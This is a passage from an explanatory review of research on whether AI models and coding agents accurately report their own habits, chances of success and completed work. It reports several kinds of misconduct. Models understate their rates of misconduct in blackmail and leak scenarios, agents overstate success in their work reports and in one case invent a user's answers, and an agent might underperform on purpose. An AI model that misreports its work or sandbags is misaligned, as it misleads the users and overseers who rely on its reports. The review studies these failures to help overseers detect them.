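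The evidence on demographic bias is stronger because about three quarters of the variation was specific to the model, there were 33 conditions, and the models saw the exact questions. Predictions about "you" scored 0.26, the same as predictions about AI agents. The predictions about "you" contained a little information that the other models' behaviour lacked, but this may only mean that the model had read the questions carefully.

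### A flattering shift

Models did predict different rates when asked about "you" rather than AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves, or 9 points lower when they saw the exact questions. On academic knowledge, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves, by 7 points when they had only a description. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results, but the direction is consistent.

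Spelling out what the test measured made some of the denials stronger. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would choose the high-scoring wrong answers in an exam 75% of the time on average, but its prediction fell to zero once the prompt described this as picking a wrong answer for points. Models also predicted almost no misconduct in scenarios about blackmail, leaks and letting someone die, even when given all the material, though measured rates reached 85% in some cases.

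Asking about AI agents instead doesn't fully solve the problem, because the answers are less flattering but not necessarily more accurate. It reduced the average understatement from 19 points to 7, but slightly increased the average size of the errors, from 25 points to 27. On the exam test, answers about AI agents were 31 points too high, while answers about "you" were 2 points too low.

### Larger models and further training

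On the four evaluations suitable for comparison, the frontier models' self-reports scored only 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models (95% interval −0.12 to 0.17), which shows no clear advantage but leaves room for a modest one. Across all twelve entries, models with more academic knowledge tended to give better self-reports (a correlation of 0.48). With so few models, this could be chance, but it might also be a real trend.

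Blandfort and Pawar then fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict how strongly a bias towards saying "yes" affected their answers on different topics. On topics outside the training data, the correlation between Llama's predictions and its behaviour rose from 0.46 to 0.93. But the training also changed the bias that the models were learning to predict. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions matched its old behaviour (0.95) better than its new behaviour (0.85).

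Only Qwen shows this clearly in the published figures. The other three models' predictions matched their new behaviour at least as well as their old behaviour. More generally, the training produced no consistent improvement across the original evaluations. A developer could train a model to describe one habit, but would have to measure that habit again to find out whether the description was still true.

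### Comparing one model with another

An overseer choosing between models needs to know whether a model that calls itself cautious is more cautious than one that does not. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about typical chatbot behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Earlier research had mostly used human personality tests, so a poor match between self-reports and behaviour might only have meant that human traits were the wrong ones to ask about.

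Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. Their answers formed five consistent scales: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The models also wrote 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of these replies on the same qualities.

The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and people's ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. People's ratings correlated 0.51 with ratings by AI judges, so they were not just noise. For guardedness, the quality people rated most reliably, the correlation between self-descriptions and people's ratings was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

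Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40. That is about 71% of the highest correlation the study could have found given how noisy the ratings were, but with only 25 models the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-described verbosity hardly predicted the number of words a model wrote (0.12), and may be closer to what people see as unnecessary additions.

Contreras ranked models by how much of a trait they appeared to have, once using direct statements and once using multiple-choice scenarios about the same behaviour. The two rankings were unrelated, so a model's answers can be very stable from day to day and still depend heavily on the questionnaire.

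Using another AI to check models' self-descriptions could make them look more accurate than they are. On responsiveness, the self-descriptions correlated 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference is barely significant, and Contreras did not correct for multiple comparisons, but it is a reason to include human ratings.

### Explanations that help an observer

Models do better when they explain an answer they have just given. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. In one task, a model reads a short description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains why. The observer, another language model, then predicts the first model's answer about a second patient who differs in at most two details, such as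 age and blood pressure.

The observer makes this prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers express the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises the observer's accuracy from 70% to 79% removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. The second patients come from real medical data, which avoids the strange cases that software can create by changing details at random.

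Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the average gain from explanations ranged from 11% to 37% among the 18 models, and accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. The average gain was largest on diabetes (43%) and smallest on moral dilemmas (6%).

Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women. Its explanation was that it followed the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

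Some of the remaining error comes from the models' own inconsistency. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) object that many tests of explanations ignore this inconsistency, even though a model's answer can change from run to run or because of a missing comma. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of inconsistency for two models. An observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 78%, compared with the 36% that explanations produced, so randomness explains part of the shortfall but not most of it.

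The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families, by 1.7 points of gain for Gemma 3 up to 4.3 for GPT-5. If observers are right 70% of the time without help, this difference amounts to only about 0.5 to 1.3 more correct predictions per hundred. Explanations from other families produced roughly nine tenths of the gain that the models' own explanations did.

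So the positive result is closer to the negative ones than it first appears. Another capable model could have written most of what makes an explanation useful, such as that chest pain during exercise suggests heart disease. The explanation can still help an overseer. A bank that wants to know how a model will treat the next loan application has a practical reason to ask for its explanation of the last one, whether or not the explanation involves self-knowledge.

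The experiments above used yes-or-no decisions about tidy lists of facts. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in real conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. In 26 of 30 replies, for instance, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a function that generates random numbers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 replies.

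They then trained models to predict whether such edits would change their own replies. The models improved a lot, but only to about the level that Claude Opus 4.8 reached by reading the conversations alone. Training models to give full explanations worked less well. The new explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the models confidently predicted specific effects that often did not occur.

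### The dispute over privileged access

The small advantage of a model's own explanations raises the question of whether models have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that they can use but an outside observer cannot. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, devised the standard test. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to answer questions about its hypothetical replies, such as "What would be the second character of your output?" They also trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. Llama predicted its own replies 17 percentage points better than GPT-4o did, although the two should have done about equally well if only those facts mattered.

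The ability was narrow. Before this training, models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. They also failed when the question concerned a longer reply, such as a story. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may silently begin to produce the reply and read the answer from it. That would be real access to its own processing, but only for replies short enough to produce internally.

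Researchers also disagree about what counts as introspection. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that a model introspects only if its method for learning about itself is more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same or less computation. By this definition, someone who learns that they have a fever by reading a thermometer has not introspected, because anyone else could read it too. They tested whether models could judge their own temperature, a setting that controls how random a language model's choice of words is. Models that had just written a "crazy" sentence nearly always said the temperature was high, whatever it really was. Models judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and neither did better than guessing.

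A further problem is that Llama may predict its own behaviour better than GPT-4o does simply because GPT-4o is a very different model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this with 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers they started from. They asked each model which of two sentences was more grammatical, and compared its answers with the probabilities that it and the other models assigned to the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model.

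These models were not trained to predict their own behaviour, so the result does not directly contradict the one for Llama, but it shows how an apparent advantage can arise without introspection. The same objection applies to the explanations that Mayne and colleagues compared, because they deliberately took the outside explanations from other model families. A model from the same family might share more of the beliefs behind the original answer and explain it just as well.

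More recent tests have mostly failed to find that models predict their own behaviour better than other models can. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and about each other, and found that the other model predicted the effects of edits as well as the model itself did. Both models are small, and larger ones might do better. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

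A model that can predict its next reply may still be unable to report its general habits accurately. Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training from *Looking Inward* with four newer models. Llama 3.3's accuracy at predicting features of single replies rose from 46% to 74%, but the score for its self-reports about general tendencies barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the computation that produces a reply already contains information about that reply, so training only has to connect this information to the answer. No single computation contains information about how often a model gives in across hundreds of conversations.

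In a different kind of experiment, researchers at Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model's activity and asked whether the model noticed anything. The more capable models sometimes did. This is evidence that they have limited access to a momentary internal state, but it isn't evidence that they know what they can do or usually do.

### Why planted behaviours gave better results

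These results seem to conflict with the experiments in which models trained to take risks called themselves bold, and models choosing a vacuum system reported the weights they gave to suction and noise. One difference is that those experiments asked directly about a named trait or attribute, whereas the sycophancy test asked for a ranking of many situations. A model that correctly said "I give in too easily" about every subject would therefore have scored zero. This difference cannot fully explain the conflict, because the questionnaire study also asked about broad traits and found almost no match between models' answers and their behaviour.

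A planted preference for risk pushes nearly all of a model's choices in the same direction, and may push its self-description that way too. Ordinary behaviour, by contrast, often depends on a detail of the prompt, such as the names of a function's inputs, and that detail is absent when an overseer later asks about the model's habits.

Tools that read a model's internal activity show the same contrast. They have helped investigators find planted habits, which can appear as ideas with no source in the prompt. But when Karvonen and colleagues used three such tools to predict how edits would affect natural behaviour, none did better than simply reading the conversation. The tools often picked up both the relevant detail and the behaviour, but the descriptions from one of them, a natural language autoencoder, explicitly connected the two for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

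The baselines also differ between planted and ordinary behaviour. Researchers who plant a behaviour usually compare the model with a copy that lacks it. They tend to choose behaviours that a general idea of AI assistants would not predict, such as a preference for weak suction, so a guess based on that idea is usually wrong. For ordinary behaviour, such a guess is often nearly right, and a model can do better only by using information about its own peculiarities.

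The planted-behaviour experiments are incomplete by the stricter standard, because most did not test whether another model trained on the same choices could have described them equally well. This suggests that an overseer could ask the same questions before and after fine-tuning. A change in the answers is a better reason to investigate than either set alone, because the model's general beliefs about AI assistants are likely to affect both.

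## Asking agents how likely they are to succeed

Before assigning a job, an overseer usually wants to know the probability that the agent will complete it. Models did poorly at predicting which academic subjects they would do well in, but a forecast for a single job can draw on the details of that job. It is also easy to check against whether the job succeeds.

### Which questions a model can answer

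In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, school maths problems, story completion and short programs. In one method, a model proposed an answer and then gave the probability that the answer was correct. In the other, the researchers gave the model only the question and trained an extra output to predict how often the model would answer correctly. For a question the model gets right six times out of ten, the ideal prediction is 60%.

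Both methods partly worked. A predictor trained only on trivia helped to separate the maths, story and programming questions that the model could answer from those it couldn't, but its probabilities on these subjects were poorly calibrated. Its forecasts also rose when the researchers added a helpful document to a question or a hint to a maths problem.

The predictor may simply have learned how hard a question is for any model. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of about equal ability that had been trained on different text. Each predicted its own successes only slightly better than the other's, so general difficulty may explain most of the result.

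### A hundred software repairs

An agent's work is harder to forecast than an answer to a trivia question, because it can take dozens of steps and any of them can go wrong. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks picked at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software problems. The solutions change 107 lines of code on average, across about four files. Three models attempted every task, and automatic tests showed whether each attempt had worked.

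The estimates came from a second agent running on the same model as the agent that did the work. Before the work began, the second agent could read the task and the existing code. During the work it read the record of the first agent's steps, and afterwards it read the finished change, but it could not run the tests. The results therefore measure how well a model can judge a task or a solution from the evidence it is given, not whether the first agent learned anything about its chances by doing the work.

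| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

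The agents mostly erred by overestimating their chances. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks gave a chance of success of 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for completed tasks gave one below 30%. Consulting several models would not have helped much. Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

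AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a random success has a higher estimate than a random failure, with ties counting as half, so guessing scores 0.5. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a graph from which it can also be calculated.)

Suppose an agent attempts five jobs. It estimates its chance of success at 90% and 70% for the two it completes, and at 80%, 70% and 60% for the three it fails. There are six ways to pair a success with a failure. The 90% estimate is higher than all three estimates for the failures, which gives three points. The 70% estimate is lower than one of them, equal to another and higher than the third, which gives one and a half points. The AUROC is 4.5 out of 6, or 0.75.

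The values in the table are much lower, and they are imprecise because each model had only 22 to 35 successes. For estimates made before the work, the 95% interval is 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT and 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude. For estimates made after the work, the intervals are 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT and 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude. The estimates may have been no better than guessing, or they may have been moderately useful.

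All three models ranked tasks by their chance of success slightly better before the work than after it, although they had less information beforehand. None of the differences is significant on its own. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution draws attention away from the difficulty of the problem. For a task that involved adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the initial estimate was 45%, because the agent might not know the exact name of an internal option. The reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a solution that looked tidy but failed.

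### Correcting the level and improving the order

An overseer can correct estimates that are too high without any help from the agent. Calibration error is a common measure of how far off they are. Researchers sort the estimates into groups of similar size, such as 70% to 80%, and calculate

error = Σ (n<sub>g</sub> / N) × |e<sub>g</sub> − s<sub>g</sub>|

where n<sub>g</sub> is the number of tasks in a group, N is the total number of tasks, e<sub>g</sub> is the group's average estimate and s<sub>g</sub> is the share of its tasks that succeeded. For GPT's estimates after the work, the error was 0.42, so a typical estimate was about 42 points away from the success rate of its group.

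Kaddour and colleagues then recalibrated these estimates with Platt scaling, which replaces each original estimate x with

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(a + bx)</sup>)

and chooses a and b to fit the outcomes of past tasks. This reduced the error to 0.01. With 100 tasks, an error that small suggests that they fitted the formula to the same tasks they tested it on, so it would probably do less well on new ones.

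Recalibration cannot improve the ranking. When b is positive, a higher x always gives a higher p, so the tasks stay in the same order and GPT's AUROC remains 0.58. For the five invented jobs, the average estimate was 74% and only 40% succeeded. Subtracting 34 points from every estimate makes the average correct, but the failure rated at 80% still ranks above the success rated at 70%.

Because GPT's original estimates barely separated successes from failures, most of the recalibrated estimates must lie fairly close to 35%. An overseer with 100 such jobs could expect about 65 failures but would have little idea which jobs to check.

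Distinguishing likely successes from likely failures more accurately requires new evidence or a better judge. One approach is to reward an agent during training for estimates that match the outcome. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that this worked for a small model in text-based household tasks, without making it worse at the tasks. The agent learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail. It did not learn to tell which of several attempts at the same task would fail, so it probably learned more about task difficulty than about its own mistakes.

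### Asking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the second agent to look for bugs and gaps in the solution before giving its estimate. A reviewer asked only whether a solution is correct may not look for them. In a task about search results in an online library, the solution was a one-line change that failed. The ordinary reviewer found the change sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further, found that a later step would still drop the new field, and gave it 25%.

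The new instructions lowered the calibration error for all three models, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Simply lowering every estimate could also have reduced the error, so the researchers compared how far the estimates fell for successes and for failures.

GPT's confidence fell by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, a general drop that recalibration could have achieved without a search for bugs. Gemini's fell by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and Claude's by 8 and 16. The search seems to have helped these two models distinguish successes from failures, and their AUROC rose to 0.57 and 0.64. The evidence is weak, since neither difference is significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09). The longer reviews also cost more than twice as much, at 52 cents per task compared with 23.

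### Accepting or declining a job

Overestimating the chance of success matters most when failure has serious consequences. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, first asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks. They turned off hidden reasoning so that the models could not solve a task before giving an estimate. Every model was overconfident, though most did better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and appeared to rank tasks better, while the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

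They then offered each model a series of nine contracts. A contract paid $1 for a correct program and charged $1 for an incorrect one, and the model gave its chance of success and said whether it accepted. An agent that wants to maximise its average profit should accept when

p > L / (G + L)

where p is its chance of success, G is the payment and L is the penalty. Here the threshold is 50%. Suppose an agent estimates its chance at 70% when it is really 40%. By its own estimate the contract is worth 0.7 × $1 − 0.3 × $1 = $0.40, so it accepts. The contract is really worth 0.4 × $1 − 0.6 × $1 = −$0.20. The agent has applied the rule correctly and still made a bad decision. With a penalty of $3 the threshold would rise to 75%, and the same agent would decline.

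The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, with some aversion to risk, but the estimates were too high, so the decisions were worse than they could have been. Barkan and colleagues take the consistency between choices and estimates as support for the idea that a stated probability reflects something the model acts on. The support is limited because the models wrote the estimate and then the decision in the same reply, so the decision may have followed from the number just written.

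The models could see their earlier contracts and the results, so they could learn from their failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts by the fifth one, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and made roughly no profit. Every model continued to predict success more than half the time, even though it was unable to complete half of the contracts and the instructions told it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

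Sonnet made money by becoming more selective. Its ranking of the contracts did not improve, but it already had some ability to tell which ones it could fulfil, and turning down more offers let it use that ability. Suppose a model can fulfil half the contracts it is offered, and accepts 70% of those and 30% of the rest. It accepts half of all offers and earns an average of 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 = $0.20 per offer. It would earn nothing on average by accepting every offer or a random half of them.

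These contracts were probably easier to rank than ordinary work. The researchers built the series from tasks that either all or none of the original models had solved, so a model could choose well from a general sense of difficulty, without knowing its own particular strengths and weaknesses.

Some later work also suggests that models are poor at learning from experience how well they perform. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that models can accurately repeat performance figures they have been given, but struggle to form trustworthy assessments of themselves from feedback on their work, which in these tests could be incomplete or wrong. An overseer who already has reliable figures can use them directly, without asking the model.

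### Estimates during the work

In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten models estimate their chances of success after every step of 499 longer software tasks. This time the estimates came from the agent doing the work. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they went along, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Four of the ten models were significantly better at ranking tasks by their chance of success at the end than at the start. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

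The Sonnet models' rankings improved at first and then got worse. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete, which separated these from the rest, but it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail.

A second agent, Claude Opus 4.5, instead became less confident as it worked. Its average estimate of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% at three quarters, ten points below its real success rate. This decline was uninformative because estimates fell by similar amounts on tasks that succeeded (46 points) and tasks that failed (38). An overseer who stopped work whenever confidence dropped would have stopped many attempts that went on to succeed.

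A copy of the agent that reads a record of the work may be more critical than the agent doing it. But the two experiments also used different models and tasks, so we can't tell from them whether this explains the difference in their results.

### More recent models

Later models also give high estimates but have some ability to rank tasks. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The model greatly overestimated its ability to resolve them, but its ranking of the promising ones was meaningful.

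GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were much less useful for answers it had already given. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models on answering questions from evidence, and Sol put its confidence in almost all its answers between 90% and 100%. In one condition, 123 answers in that range had an average confidence of 98.5%, but 83% were correct. Estimates this close together give an overseer little help in picking out the answers most likely to be wrong. Claude Fable 5's estimates were more spread out.

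*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models, with two models small enough to run on a personal computer. Each model estimated its chances of success on 100 command-line tasks, then attempted every task 32 times.

| Model | Average estimate | Success on a single attempt | At least one success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 92% |
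| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 85% |

All three were overconfident about a single attempt, the small models more so. But each average estimate is below the share of tasks that the model completed at least once. These averages are therefore not too high if competence means being able to do a task at all, but they are a poor guide to performance, which is usually what an overseer cares about.

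This reading favours the small models less when the tasks are considered one at a time. On one task from a harder set, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B never did. A rare success is also of little use if nobody can recognise it. When Qwen3.5-9B chose the best of its 32 attempts at each of the original 100 tasks, its choice was correct only 54% of the time.

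In the most demanding test of recent models, Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, asked ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to accept or reject finished code instead of giving a probability. Each incorrect solution was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request, so judging the difficulty of the request could not distinguish them.

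The seven Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted between 77% and 95% of the incorrect solutions. The three GPT models were stricter, but they rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. To measure how well the models told correct solutions from incorrect ones, separately from how strict they were, Cuadron and Gupta used Youden's J, the share of incorrect solutions rejected minus the share of correct solutions rejected. No model's J exceeded 0.15. For yes-or-no verdicts, AUROC equals (1 + J) / 2, so the best reviewer's AUROC was about 0.575. The strict and lenient models therefore differed far more in how often they accepted solutions than in how well they judged them.

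### When agents understate what they can do

In most of the errors above, agents overstate their success, which is the more familiar problem, including in real work. An agent that rejects its own correct work underrates itself, and this can also mislead an overseer. The overseer may give a person a job that the agent could have done, or conclude that a system lacks a dangerous ability that it has.

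In preliminary experiments reported in *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had agents recreate existing programs from scratch and then rate their work from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, sometimes giving a score in the mid-90s to programs that passed fewer than half of the hidden tests. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than ten points. For example, it gave itself 86 for each of two programs that actually scored 99.5 and 96.7.

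This may not mean that Opus 5 was better at judging its own work or more cautious in its estimates. Its programs scored 96.8% overall, so it had almost no room to overrate them. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had often estimated their scores at near 80 regardless of the result. A model that habitually says "about 85" will seem overconfident when it scores 60 and underconfident when it scores 97, even if its ability to judge its work hasn't changed. Opus 5 still greatly overestimated its score on one very large program, where it and Sol both guessed about 70 but scored 7 and 14.5, respectively.

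If this explanation is right, a correction fitted to one model could do harm when applied to its successor. An overseer who had learned to subtract 20 points from Opus 4.8's scores would have made Opus 5's less accurate. Overseers have to recalibrate for each new model, and probably for each new kind of task.

Pressure from a user can also lower an agent's confidence in good work. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) tested five models that had judged whether code met a list of requirements. After a mistaken complaint with no evidence, their confidence fell whether or not the code was right, and they reversed 12.2% of their correct verdicts that a requirement had been met. When the agents recorded their judgement before seeing the complaint and had to follow a rule for revising it, they reversed one verdict in 6,130. An overseer who wants an agent's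 own estimate should therefore ask for it before expressing any doubt.

An agent could also understate its ability on purpose. Barkan and colleagues point out that an agent aiming for a particular low score on a test would need to know which questions it could answer. An overconfident agent would fail some questions it expected to get right and score below its target, which might make the deception easier to detect. This protection would weaken as agents became better at judging their own ability.

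Agents also underestimate their speed. In the main experiment of Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, three recent agents forecast how long they would need for 222 tasks. The forecasts were too long 83% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol, 66% for GPT-6 Astra and 63% for Claude Fable 5.1. Each agent's median forecast was 15 minutes, but their actual median times were 6, 10 and 13 minutes. People, by contrast, tend to underestimate how long their own work will take.

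Sol's forecasts were on average about three times as long as the time it actually took, for both short and long tasks, so dividing them by three would remove much of the error. Without that correction, an overseer with an hour to spare might turn down a job that Sol forecast would take two hours, when it would probably have taken about 40 minutes.

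## Field studies of what coding agents say they did

Agents tend to be overconfident when they forecast their success. After a job, the user has the agent's work report, its closing message about what it did. Someone who gives an agent a small repair and reads that everything now works will probably trust it with a larger one. Many users check little else. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites interviews in which developers relied on summaries and spot checks instead of reading the full record.

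A coding agent's report of its work is easier to check than a model's description of its habits, because a log records the agent's actions on the same job. The agent chooses the commands whose results are logged, but it doesn't write the log itself. Researchers can therefore compare reports with logs across thousands of real jobs without planting a behaviour or designing a test.

### Recordings of real work

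Most of this research uses the recordings described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). They come from public software projects whose developers have installed Entire, a tool that records their work with coding agents. Each recording contains the user's messages, the agent's replies and its tool calls, which are single actions such as reading a file or running a command. Entire also links each session to the code the developer kept. The first release, in April 2026, covered 205 projects. By September the collection had almost 18,000 sessions from 707 projects, with two million tool calls.

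The developers are volunteers who adopted a new tool early and work in public, so company projects are missing from the data. About 16% of the sessions come from the project that develops Entire. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounts for 69% of sessions in the September release and 85% in the April one.

Some failures are also missing from the public record, because a session may never reach it if the user throws away everything the agent produced. An AI judge gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the true average would be 58.6 if a fifth of all sessions had been abandoned and deserved a zero. Some of the agents' worst reports on their work may be missing too.

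### A database repair that failed

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, used these recordings to study "unfaithful" claims, which are claims an agent makes about its own work that are false or unsupported by its records. In one session, a user's program kept failing because its database had no tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them and told the user that the tables would now exist before anything tried to read them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors.

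When the user objected, the agent reread the routine and found that it discarded any block of database commands that began with a comment. Every block began with one, so the routine never created a table.

The log shows that the agent had added the calls. The agent inferred from this, without checking, that the tables would exist, so the agent's report overstated what this attempt had achieved. The failed repair is weaker evidence about the agent's competence, because the agent could find the fault once it had a reason to look.

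Here the code contradicted the claim, since a close reading of the routine would show that it did nothing. Other claims go beyond the evidence without contradicting it. In another session, an agent ran a program that checks code for errors, but kept only the line of output showing that it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent then reported "All clean." That line showed that the check had run but not whether it had found errors, and a later check did find one. An unsupported claim can still be true, so an overseer who finds one should run the missing check before assuming that the work is bad.

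### How often reports are wrong

Yang and colleagues selected 500 sessions at random and took one report from each session that had one. After they removed messages that were not work reports or that they could not classify, 435 reports remained. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the conversation and log up to that point, and another verified the results. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 contained one, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more.

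A single wrong claim puts even a long report in this group, so the share of unfaithful claims is lower. The accuracy figures for the researchers' automated detector imply that about 480 of 2,356 claims, or one in five, were unfaithful. The 37.24% figure describes this sample and is not a precise estimate for the whole collection. It may be too low, because the researchers did not count unresolved claims as unfaithful.

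Serious cases are much rarer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organisation Transluce (2026), found severe overselling in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. A misleading claim counted as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting untested code into live use, and the transcript contained proof. Honest mistakes did not count. In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a design, but its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a choice for each and saved them as the user's decisions. The 1.8% is compatible with the 37.24% because most unfaithful claims are less serious than this.

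Users do not seem to challenge most false claims they receive. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions, 5,785 from SWE-chat and the rest from another recording tool, SpecStory. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly corrected or objected to the agent. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of these. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading the request (26.95%) were more common.

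That makes about 3,640 episodes of misreporting, so at most 18% of the sessions contained one. Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in 37% of reports, even though they examined only one report per session. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that users don't comment on many false or unsupported claims, either because they miss them or because they don't think they're worth arguing about.

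Misreporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but it did not necessarily become more frequent, because the total number of episodes per user message fell over the same period. The rise in share was not statistically significant when Tang and colleagues analyzed code-editor agents and command-line agents separately. The agents' reporting may have improved, but more slowly than their coding.

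Agents corrected the problem unprompted in 2.99% of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, and after an objection in 91.49%. The method exaggerates this difference because it searches for episodes in which a developer objected, so it misses most mistakes that an agent catches before the developer does.

These studies are not fully independent, because all of them use SWE-chat, at least in part, and Yang and colleagues found their challenged claims through labels that Tang and colleagues had assigned. The April release, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, consists mostly of Claude Code sessions from early 2026. Agreement between the studies is therefore weak evidence about other companies' agents, or about agents released since.

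### Claims that users challenged

Yang and colleagues used the random sample to measure how common unfaithful claims are. To find out what kinds there are, they used a separate set of 395 claims from cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted the problem. They could not settle 56 of these from the records, and they sorted the other 339 into four categories.

| Category | Claims | Share | Example |
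|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong copy of the project |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | The agent counted 14 items on a to-do list that had 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | The agent blamed one component for missing sound without testing it separately |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | The agent called a new version "healthy" when the health check had tested the old one |

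A few claims belong to more than one category. The shares describe problems that users noticed and agents admitted, so the mix in ordinary reports may be different. A user is more likely to notice a broken feature than a wrong explanation of a successful fix.

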